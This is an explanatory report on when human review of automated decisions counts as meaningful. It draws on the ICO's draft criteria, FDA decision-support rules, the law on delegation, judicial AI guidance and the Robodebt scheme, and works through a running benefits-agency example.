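The list is not exhaustive, and the person should apply it to every decision. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The person must act before the organisation applies the decision and while they can still change it. Entering the data does not count, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before anyone's case comes up. Organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved.

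One of the ICO's examples shows that a person can still take the decision when a process relies heavily on automation. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, which prompts an HR manager to review the data and decide to issue a warning.

The benefits agency's refusal is harder to defend. The engineer's monitoring does not count because it does not cover individual claims, and the judge becomes involved too late. The clinician and the official both handled the claim in time, but their contributions do not count even when combined, because neither considered the bad weeks. Under the ICO's criteria, the system probably took this decision alone.

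The criteria are not final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November, and no final version had appeared by early December.

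Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May also oblige the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Anyone drafting a contract in the meantime can cite Article 22A as law, but should present the five criteria, the timing rule and the view on spot checks as the regulator's draft interpretation, which a court could reject.

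### What employers called decision support

The ICO had already compared the test with practice in recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most used automated tools early in hiring, often for jobs that attract very large numbers of applicants. *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

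The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same review, reports that the evidence suggested employers' tools were making decisions. Most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager clicked "reject" each time, so a log of clicks would not show which candidates' answers the manager had weighed and which nobody had read.

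A single hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, and the automated ones are mostly rejections. The ICO tells employers either to involve a person meaningfully for every candidate or to provide the legal safeguards. Many employers had not provided the safeguards because they did not think they were taking automated decisions, but they often had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good starting point.

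The review has limits as evidence. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them, name them or study what happened to candidates. The ICO concluded that "many" employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, but gave no proportion. It still acted on the findings. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO reports that it wrote to 16 organisations, which committed to improving their practices. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has also chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

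The findings also cast doubt on official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement, and notes that organisations often call these systems "decision support". The recruitment review raises another possibility, that many businesses don't recognise the automated decisions they take. The assessment also cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but the manager in the case study could have said the same.

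In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

The ICO's five criteria do not mention independence. An official who saw "refuse" before opening the letter could satisfy all five and still read the letter with a refusal in mind. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. The committee can only recommend changes to the law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint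 Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### The clinician's version

American medical-device law applies a similar idea to software rather than to individual decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that makes recommendations to clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

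The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes the information a clinician needs to review the software's recommendations independently. The developer should state what the software is for and who should use it, explain in plain language how it reaches its recommendations and what data they are based on, and show any known limitations and missing information. The FDA also recognises that a clinician who has to decide urgently may not have time for an independent review.

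The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, partly because of automation bias, since people are more inclined to accept a single answer. The 2026 revision is more lenient where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The FDA's criterion depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it even if a busy clinician never looks at the basis for a recommendation. The British test depends on what somebody did with a particular case. Software that fails the FDA's criterion becomes subject to device regulation, which mainly concerns the vendor, whereas a decision that fails the British test gives rights to the person it affects.

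The FDA's rule would not cover the benefits system, which helps decide who receives money rather than how to treat anyone, but the rule does suggest a better design. If the summary had linked each statement to a passage in the consultant's letter and marked the passages it left out, the clinician would have had a good chance of noticing the bad weeks.

### Ten thousand claims and 800 hours

Whether anyone can review the basis of a recommendation depends heavily on time. Suppose the agency has one reviewer, whose other duties leave 800 hours a year for reading files. That is 4.8 minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. If it takes 25 minutes to read a file properly, the reviewer can read 1,920 files and has to sign the other 8,080 unread.

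| Test | 1,920 files read in full | 8,080 files signed unread |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | Probably the reviewer's decisions, if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change them | Solely automated, because the signature is a token gesture |
| The SCHUFA ruling | Depends on how strongly the reviewer draws on the recommendation | The recommendation is probably itself the decision |
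| Article 22A of the UK GDPR, as the ICO's draft interprets it | The reviewer's decisions, if the other criteria are also met | Solely automated, however carefully the reviewer read the rest |
| The FDA's criterion, by analogy | Depends on whether the system's design allows independent review | The same answer, because the criterion applies to the product |

Spreading the time evenly could raise the number of automated decisions from 8,080 to 10,000. In 4.8 minutes per case, the reviewer could read the system's summary and skim the letter, which might not count as taking the relevant data into account.

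If the claims contained no sensitive data, a British agency could accept that the 8,080 decisions were automated and provide the safeguards. It would have to reserve some of the reviewer's time for claimants who asked for human intervention. If a tenth of all claimants asked, their 808 files would take about 337 hours.

But medical evidence is sensitive data, so the safeguards alone are not enough. According to the ICO, the agency would also need either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, together with a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. Consent is unlikely to work, because someone who needs the money can hardly refuse. A benefit claim is not a contract, so the agency would have to rely on a law. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many of the minister's decisions, so a government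 department could argue that it has the authority. If an agency had no such law, all 8,080 decisions would be unlawful.

The agency might instead ask the reviewer to read only the proposed refusals. The reviewer could do this in 800 hours if the system recommended refusing no more than 1,920 claims, or 19.2% of the total. The unread grants would still be solely automated, because under the ICO's draft, approving a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing one does. The parallel rules for law enforcement, set out in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same definition of "solely" but cover only adverse effects. The general rules have no such limit, so the agency would need legal authority for its automatic grants even though few claimants would complain about them.

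Fixed rules would help a little. The ICO does not count a system as taking a decision when it only applies a rule a person has already set, such as rejecting job applicants who have no right to work in the UK. The agency could automatically turn away claims from people who live outside its area, if residence is a strict condition. This would not cover reading a consultant's letter, because the system evaluates what the consultant wrote about the claimant. Reading every file would take about 4,167 hours, the work of just over five such reviewers.

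### Why a human decision can still lack oversight

The British test applies to one decision at a time, but oversight is meant to reduce the risks of the whole system. Suppose the agency hires those reviewers, and they meet all five criteria for every claim. One notices that a summary has left out a claimant's bad weeks, grants the claim and opens the next file. Another does the same a month later. A person now takes every decision, but if the agency has assigned nobody to collect these corrections, the vendor never learns that its system mishandles fluctuating conditions. The omissions continue, and tired reviewers will miss some of them.

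The test also does not measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. A person can count in law as having taken a decision even if the system led them to decide badly. In the EDPS's example, wrong AI ratings misled radiologists, who would probably have met the ICO's criteria if they had been deciding about real patients.

If a person's involvement is meaningful enough to pass the test, the claimant loses the specific rights that come with an automated decision, including the right to have a person look at it. She can still appeal to the tribunal. The ICO suggests that meaningful involvement can itself work as a safeguard, which is reasonable if the reviewer is competent. But if reviewers satisfy the criteria and still miss the same omissions as the system, the claimant has lost those rights without gaining an effective safeguard.

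Conversely, a solely automated process can have good oversight. The engineer who can withdraw a faulty version has a switch, in Baum and Laux's sense, whether or not anyone reads individual claims. Spot checks are also useful, even though they fail the British test. If the reviewer chose the 1,920 files at random and found mistakes in 4% of the recommendations, the true rate across all 10,000 would probably be within one percentage point of that. Reading only the proposed refusals would not uncover wrongful grants. An agency that dropped random checks because they do not count as human involvement would lose a good way to find out how often its system is wrong.

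## What it means to delegate a task to an AI system

An official who signs a refusal without considering the claim has in practice let the AI system decide it. It is harder to say whether the agency has delegated the decision, because professions use "delegation" to mean different things. To a public lawyer, it means passing on a legal power. To a doctor, it means asking a colleague to provide part of a patient's care. Judges mostly use the word when warning about work they must do themselves. Software engineers delegate to a program by giving it permission to act.

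### Powers that belong to an office

Statutes usually give a power to a named office-holder, such as a minister, who can pass it on only as far as the law allows. This protects Parliament's choice of who should use the power and answer for it. But no minister could personally decide thousands of benefit claims. British law deals with this through the Carltona principle, named after a company whose factory the government requisitioned during the Second World War. The company argued that the order was invalid because an official had signed it instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 1943. The UK Supreme Court summarises the ruling as holding that responsible officials normally exercise ministers' powers under the ministers' authority.

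Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's alter ego, so the official's decision is legally the minister's own and, strictly speaking, has not been delegated. The Court of Appeal justified this by pointing out that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do, and for giving important work to anyone too junior for it.

A minister could also answer to Parliament for choosing a bad AI system, but it is doubtful whether a purchased program can be a minister's alter ego. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns public bodies not to assume that the Carltona principle extends to automated systems. They also should not assume that a statutory power to delegate to a person covers delegation to a machine, since legislators often did not have machines in mind. Sales thinks the issue may not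 be significant when a human actively makes the decision with AI as an aid. It becomes serious when no human takes part in individual cases, and the public body must then ask whether it has the legal power to decide this way.

Parliament can answer that question in advance, as it did in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, Daly doubts how useful such provisions are, because the decision-maker must still comply with the rest of administrative law. Parliament can also require a minister to act in person. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a minister should have personally considered the order that detained the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams in 1973. According to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, Parliament passed provisions in 2023 meant to reverse the ruling retrospectively.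 The limits of the principle are disputed even for human officials.

The benefits agency's lawyer would probably say that the agency has delegated nothing, because an official still signs each refusal. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) shows why that answer often succeeds and why it is unsatisfactory. Courts look mainly at who takes the final decision. In one case, colleges issued confirmations that they had accepted foreign students, and the Home Office relied heavily on these when granting visas. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation, because immigration officials still made the final decision and refused a significant number of applicants who had a confirmation. In an older case, a minister had a policy of refusing to allow mineral working on certain land if the agriculture minister opposed it. A court held that the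 policy was unlawful because it in effect let the agriculture minister's objection decide the matter.

Butler objects that developers exercise much of the discretion before the final decision. They choose the training data, the type of model and the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and the official who signs may not know that anyone made these choices. In the example, someone at the vendor decided how the system should summarize a letter about a condition that comes and goes. That choice affected the claim more than the signature did, but a court looking for the final decision might never examine it.

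A High Court case about punts on the River Cam suggests an alternative. The court held that the river's governing body could not delegate its policy on prosecutions, but could let its river manager decide on individual prosecutions within that policy. An agency that followed this approach might let a system handle individual claims if senior officials had set the policy it applied, including how it should treat fluctuating symptoms. Butler admits that the line between policy and operations is blurred, and that higher courts have not adopted this approach. He concludes that the law on delegation will struggle to control public algorithms without other reforms, such as better procurement and disclosure of design choices. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* stresses that a public body remains accountable even when a private company supplies the technology.

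### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an office-holder can use a power without anyone having made up their mind. A taxpayer who owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request had the power to do so but wrongly believed that such a large sum needed a senior colleague's approval. He typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the letter without reading it.

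According to the letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 if it was paid by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" included interest. The taxpayer showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

All three appeal judges read the letter as accepting the payment in full settlement. Two of them still held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

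The third judge, Duncan Kerr, would have judged the case from the outside, by asking whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs an incorrect typed version without checking it. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by citing what its officer privately intended. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as machines take over work that used to require human thought. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

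The case involved a badly worded template rather than a system that assessed anything, and both sides accepted that cancelling the interest required a decision. But Daly notes that someone might use the majority's reasoning to argue that a machine's decision is not a decision, although a statute that expressly authorised automation would weaken the argument. The legal article *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision".

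If an official at the benefits agency signs a refusal unread, data protection law treats it as an automated decision, but under the majority's test it might not be a decision at all, unless signing counts as reaching a conclusion. The agency could then disown a grant that an official had signed unread, even after the claimant had signed a lease relying on it. Kerr's test protects the claimant better, because a letter that looks like a decision would count as one until the agency lawfully corrected it.

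### What a doctor still answers for

Doctors have more detailed rules about delegation, but the rules assume that the delegate is a person. *Delegation and referral*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, defines delegation as asking a colleague to take responsibility for providing care or treatment on the doctor's behalf. Referral means arranging for another professional or service to take over part or all of the patient's care.

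A doctor who delegates must be confident that the colleague has the necessary skills or will have adequate supervision, and must give clear instructions about what needs doing, by whom and by when. The doctor remains accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, the steps they take to keep the patient safe and, if they are the responsible consultant, the patient's overall management. A doctor who has followed the guidance is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do. The colleague must understand the task and seek help if they become concerned that they cannot do it safely.

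This division works because a colleague, unlike an AI system, can accept some of the responsibility. No regulator can question an AI system or remove it from a professional register. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* accordingly treats AI tools like other medical devices. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with the tools, and the developers, employers or doctors who create, test and update them are responsible for that work. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* also leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. A doctor who relies on a wrong summary therefore probably cannot use the protection the guidance gives someone who delegates properly to a colleague.

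Regulators have had few opportunities to apply these principles. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council received six complaints of this new kind, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. Two complaints from 2025 had led to investigations, one of which was still open. It is still unclear how much checking a regulator would expect from a doctor whose hospital told them to use the tool.

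The medical distinction also helps explain what went wrong in the benefits agency. The official acted as if they had referred the medical part of the claim to the clinician, who would take it over entirely, while the clinician acted as if the official had delegated only a check of the diagnosis and medication. The guidance covers patient care, so it does not govern this arrangement, but following its requirement for clear instructions would have exposed the difference. An instruction to "compare the whole letter with the summary, including how symptoms vary" would have made a misunderstanding much less likely.

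### What a judge cannot give away

Judges routinely ask clerks to research points of law and draft text, but must make the decisions themselves. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026 for England and Wales, applies the same principle to software, stating that AI will support judicial decision-making but not replace it. The statement guides senior judges and administrators who are adopting AI tools for the courts, and complements earlier guidance on how individual judges should use them.

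That earlier guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) quotes Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, who stressed that judges are personally responsible for all material produced in their name. Judges remain responsible even when a competent assistant did the work, so the rule is stricter than the one for doctors who delegate to colleagues.

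The updated guidance suggests that AI may help with administration and with summarising large bodies of text, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Summarising is also risky, and it is the task that failed in the benefits agency. A judge who read only a summary with a similar gap could analyse the law perfectly and still decide the case wrongly because of what was left out.

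In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued similar interim guidance for federal courts. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It holds people who use AI or approve its use accountable for all the work that AI helps to produce.

Colombia's Constitutional Court applied the principle in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge had asked ChatGPT legal questions and included the answers in a judgment about health care for an autistic child. The court held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, but found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to produce guidelines.

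The Colombian test depends on whether the judge decided before consulting the chatbot, which outsiders can rarely verify. A judge who consults a chatbot first and then writes convincing reasons may produce the same text as one who decided first. Like the majority in Pintarich, the court had to establish what had happened in someone's mind. A dated note of the judge's provisional view, like Mitchell and colleagues' pre-commitment, would be better evidence than a later recollection.

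### The withdrawn American orders

In two cases from July 2025, a task passed to AI without the judge's knowledge. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it contained made-up quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

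Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them in October 2025. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, although the judge's office did not allow it. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual review.

The judges had given the drafting to their staff, as judges normally do, and the staff then gave part of it to a program. The usual rule in administrative law is that a person who holds a delegated power cannot delegate it again without authority. A definition of delegation that covered only the judges' instructions to their staff would have fit both offices but left out the program that caused the trouble. The definition therefore needs to specify whether the person who receives a task may pass it on, and to what.

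The cases also show that a prohibition alone can fail, since the New Jersey office already had a rule against the use that caused the errors. Neals said he had since put his unwritten policy into writing. Wingate introduced a second review of drafts and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cited, which lets the judge check the citations even if a staff member conceals the use of AI.

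### Permissions for software agents

Vendors often describe delegation in terms of what a program can do. To carry out a task, an AI agent needs access to files, databases and other software, which a person or organisation grants as a set of permissions. If the vendor upgraded the agency's system to an agent, the agent might have permission to open a claimant's file, write a recommendation in it and request missing evidence from a hospital. If it also had permission to send the final letter, it could refuse a claim rather than only recommend a refusal.

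*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, defines delegation more broadly, as a series of decisions about allocating a task. These decisions also involve transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, setting clear roles and boundaries, making the intention clear, and establishing trust between the parties. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the paper recommends passing on only the permissions that part requires. For example, an agent that asked a second program to translate a letter would not give it access to the claimant's bank details.

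The technical side of this is useful to any profession because software can enforce a permission, whereas a policy given to an intern depends on the intern following it. But the transfer of accountability is hard to reconcile with how public bodies use that word. A program cannot face consequences for its conduct, so a person or organisation must remain accountable to a tribunal or parliament. An agent can take on responsibility for a step only in the weaker sense that it is expected to carry it out.

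The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a 37-page call for evidence on 8 October that explains how it currently reads the law on AI agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its themes include security, accountability, automated decisions and who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and bears the main legal duties. The regulator warns that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when the technology acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). The call for evidence is not binding, but the responses will inform the regulator's statutory code.

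A system can therefore have technical permission to act without legal authority, or the reverse. An engineer could give the agency's system access to the mail server in a few minutes, and the system could then send refusals that no law allowed it to issue. A statute might also allow a computer to decide claims while a careful agency gives the system no means of sending anything. Anyone who asks whether the system is "authorised to refuse claims" needs to say whether they mean technical permission or legal authority.

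### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can result when an automated process lacks legal authority. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated process, which involved no AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. Entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, so the average could be badly wrong.

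Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging this over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The person correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as though they hid A$1,000 each fortnight.

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch in the records mainly as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government handed that work partly to the people under suspicion and partly to a formula. Benefit recipients had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not respond or could not prove what they had earned, the process could use their average income to calculate a debt.

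Australia's social security law already allowed the department's head to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, but it did not allow the department to establish a debt by assuming that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. A general permission to automate could not make that method lawful, and the method would have been just as unlawful if an official had done the calculation by hand.

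The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation, but that the proposal put to ministers the next year did not reveal the problem. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

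The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. People would receive plain-language explanations and have a clear way to seek review, and independent experts would have access to the underlying rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a public body monitor and audit these decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. A narrower reform, an amendment to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations covered by the Act to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This disclosure would not have given Robodebt the legal authority it lacked.

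### What a common definition must state

The professions can share a definition of delegation and still keep their own rules. A workable definition is giving a task, and some authority to carry it out, to another person or system while keeping defined responsibilities. This definition alone would not settle many disputes, so each delegation also needs a short record with five entries. The cases show what can happen when an entry is missing or vague.

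| Entry | In the benefits agency | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Summarise the medical evidence, including how symptoms vary, and recommend "grant" or "refuse" | Robodebt replaced an inquiry with a calculation |
| The source of authority | The statute that lets officials decide claims, and any provision that allows automation | Robodebt's authority to use computers did not cover averaging |
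| The limits | The system may not issue a decision or pass the file to another program | Court staff passed their drafting to AI tools |
| The power to recall it | A named manager can suspend the system, and officials can lawfully correct decisions already sent | The Australian tax office treated its own letter as no decision |
| Who answers for the result | The agency answers to the claimant and the tribunal, and a named official for each refusal | A clinician and an official each assume that the other has checked |

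Recall has two parts, stopping the system and correcting its past decisions, because stopping it does not help people it has already harmed. The American judges could withdraw their own orders once lawyers complained. The benefits agency can switch off its system in a minute, but the claimant with multiple sclerosis still needs somebody to reopen her refused claim.

The last entry should name the person or body that must answer to each forum, never the system itself. It needs to be specific because the tribunal could not tell from "the agency is responsible" who had read the letter. The entry can also record that the vendor answers to the agency for building and testing the system, while the contract determines who pays.

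If they applied the record to the original claim, the lawyer, the engineer and the clinician could all agree that the agency delegated the summary and recommendation but kept the refusal. They could also see that the system failed at part of its task, and that the official did not do what keeping the refusal required. Without the record, the lawyer would say that nobody delegated the refusal because the official signed it. The engineer would say that the agency had delegated the recommendation by giving the system permission to write one, and the clinician would say that they had merely used a tool.

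The record might still misstate the system's authority. A vendor's engineer can describe the permissions accurately without knowing whether the statute allows them, and a lawyer may not realise that "summarise" includes choosing which symptoms the official will see. The agency should have both sign the record, along with a clinician who can judge whether the limits make medical sense.

### Delegation that nobody decided on

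Records of this kind describe what an organisation meant to delegate, but its staff can delegate more through habit. Suppose that officials depart from the system's recommendation in 800 of the agency's 10,000 claims in the first year, but in only 50 by the third. Nobody has changed the policy, the permissions or the wording on the form, and the official formally still has the final say.

This can happen without anyone being lazy. If officials must write a page of reasons to depart from a recommendation but only click a button to accept it, each departure takes time they could spend on other claims. A manager may then ask why one official is slower than the rest. New staff learn from colleagues who rarely disagree with the system, and they come to see disagreement as a mistake.

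Sales warns that officials may come to rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result, and that weakening judgement could lead to improper delegation. Zerilli quotes a 2018 passage by the legal scholar Marion Oswald, who describes two ways this could be unlawful in English law. Staff who unthinkingly follow a system that their own organisation built could be "fettering" its discretion, which means binding themselves so tightly to a rule that they no longer consider individual cases. If an outside company developed or runs the system, a court could regard them as illegally delegating the decision to it. The benefits agency bought its system, so it risks a finding of illegal delegation as well as one of fettering.

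But a claimant would have to prove it. In the student visa case, the officials' frequent refusals helped show that they still made the final decisions. Fifty departures in 10,000 claims would be much weaker evidence of that, but the figure would still be ambiguous because the vendor might have improved the system.

The tribunal's results could help show whether the system had improved or officials had stopped paying attention. If departures fell from 800 to 50 and successful appeals fell just as sharply, the system may well have improved. If the tribunal kept overturning as many refusals as before, officials had probably stopped catching mistakes. The comparison is rough, because many people never appeal and the mix of claims can change. The agency could also look separately at claims involving fluctuating conditions, where it already knows that the summaries are weak. If officials almost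 never departed from the recommendation even there, it would be hard to argue that the officials who signed the decisions had actually made them.

The common definition needs a rule for unintended delegation, because its other entries cover only cases where somebody chose to delegate. When a system's output regularly settles a matter that the record reserves for a person, the agency should record an unintended delegation from the date it finds the pattern, and review the earlier cases. It can then give officials the time and information they need to make the decision themselves again, and require a sentence of reasons whether they accept or reject the recommendation. Or it can delegate the decision openly, if the law allows this and the agency can provide the safeguards that automated decisions require. A quota for disagreement would be a poor remedy, because officials could meet it by overruling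 good recommendations.

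## What counts as an error

The agency must decide what counts as a mistake before it can tell whether its officials have stopped catching the system's mistakes. Engineers, clinicians, lawyers and benefit managers all have written definitions, but each profession judges events against a different standard, which may be a specification, the right answer, good care, the law, or a rule about who repays money. The same refusal can meet some of these standards and breach others.

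### Faults, failures and wrong answers

Software engineers separate three things that most people would call an error. A person makes a mistake, for example by misreading a requirement. The mistake leaves a fault, also called a defect or bug, in the software. When the software runs under certain conditions, the fault can cause a failure, which is observable wrong behaviour. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody enters the data that would trigger it.

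Technical sources use the word "error" for different points in the sequence that leads to a system failure. The engineers' association IEEE, in its 2009 standard for classifying software anomalies, defines an error as a human action that produces an incorrect result. In a widely used 2004 taxonomy by Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues, an error is a wrong state inside the running system, which follows a fault and may lead to a failure. If a programmer sets the wrong limit on document length and the system drops the last page of a consultant's letter, the error is the programmer's action under the IEEE standard but the shortened text in the computer's memory under the taxonomy.

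Engineers usually judge failure against a specification. If the vendor promised summaries that covered diagnosis and medication, and the contract never mentioned symptoms that come and go, then a summary that omits a claimant's bad weeks meets the specification. The vendor has nothing to repair, even though the claimant has lost her money. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by treating an inadequate specification as a possible cause of failure. Their approach directs attention to whoever wrote the specification, which may well have been the agency.

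Specialists in machine learning usually identify errors by comparing a system's outputs with the right answers for a set of cases, because a learning system can give a wrong answer even when its code works as intended. A false positive is a "yes" where the right answer is "no", and a false negative is the reverse. The same mistake can be either, depending on the question. If the system is used to find people who are entitled to support, a wrongful refusal is a false negative, but if a fraud team uses it to find people who are not entitled, the same refusal is a false positive. A contract that capped "false positives" at 5% without stating the question could therefore limit either wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals.

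Suppose that 4,000 of the agency's 10,000 claimants are entitled to support. The system wrongly recommends refusing 400 of them and wrongly recommends granting support to 300 others. The vendor can advertise 93% accuracy. A disability charity can say that the system recommends refusing one entitled person in ten, and a fraud team can say that it recommends support for one unentitled person in twenty. An official reviewing a recommended refusal needs to know how often those recommendations are wrong, which is 400 times in 6,100, or about 6.6%.

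Calculating any of these figures requires knowing the right answers. If the vendor takes those answers from officials' past decisions, a system that reproduces the decisions, mistakes included, will get a perfect score. The figures also measure the model as a whole, which directs attention to the vendor but doesn't explain why a particular recommendation was wrong or how it affected the claimant.

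### Medical error and use error

Medicine distinguishes errors in care from harm to the patient. *To Err Is Human*, an influential 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, defines an error as a failure to complete a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan to achieve an aim. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's underlying condition. A patient who reacts badly to a correctly prescribed drug has suffered an adverse event without an error. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it, there has been an error but no adverse event, and safety staff would call it a near miss.

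The agency's clinician probably made an error in this sense, because checking only the diagnosis and medication was the wrong plan for finding out whether the summary was sound. But the definition is broad, and the family doctors whom Elder and colleagues surveyed split almost evenly on whether a dropped blood tube was an error, although it clearly met the definition. "Adverse event" fits the agency only by analogy, since the claimant's hardship came from being refused money, not from treatment. The term is still useful there because using it leads someone to ask what happened to her.

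IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, defines a "use error" as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Safety engineers prefer the term to the older "user error", which blames the user before anyone has investigated. If many nurses press the wrong button on a pump, the fault may be in the layout of the buttons. An official who clicks "accept" believing it opens the full letter has made a use error, and the first thing to examine is the screen.

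The standard excludes abnormal use, which means deliberately using the device in a way the manufacturer did not intend. The definition doesn't settle whether this covers an official who knowingly signs claims without reading them. A vendor could argue that it does. The agency could reply that an official with 45 claims a day was bound to sign some of them unread, and that the vendor knew the volume when it sold the system.

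### Errors that courts correct, and errors they leave alone

Lawyers distinguish errors of law from errors of fact. An official who misreads the statute, ignores evidence the law required them to consider, or gives inadequate reasons has made an error of law. An official who believes that a claimant can walk 200 metres when she can manage only 20 has made an error of fact. In British benefit cases, the first tribunal can correct both and decide the claim afresh, but a further appeal can succeed only on an error of law. Lawyers therefore have a reason to present mistakes of fact as errors of law. An official who overlooks evidence of a claimant's bad weeks gets a fact wrong but also fails to consider relevant evidence, and only that failure would support a further appeal.

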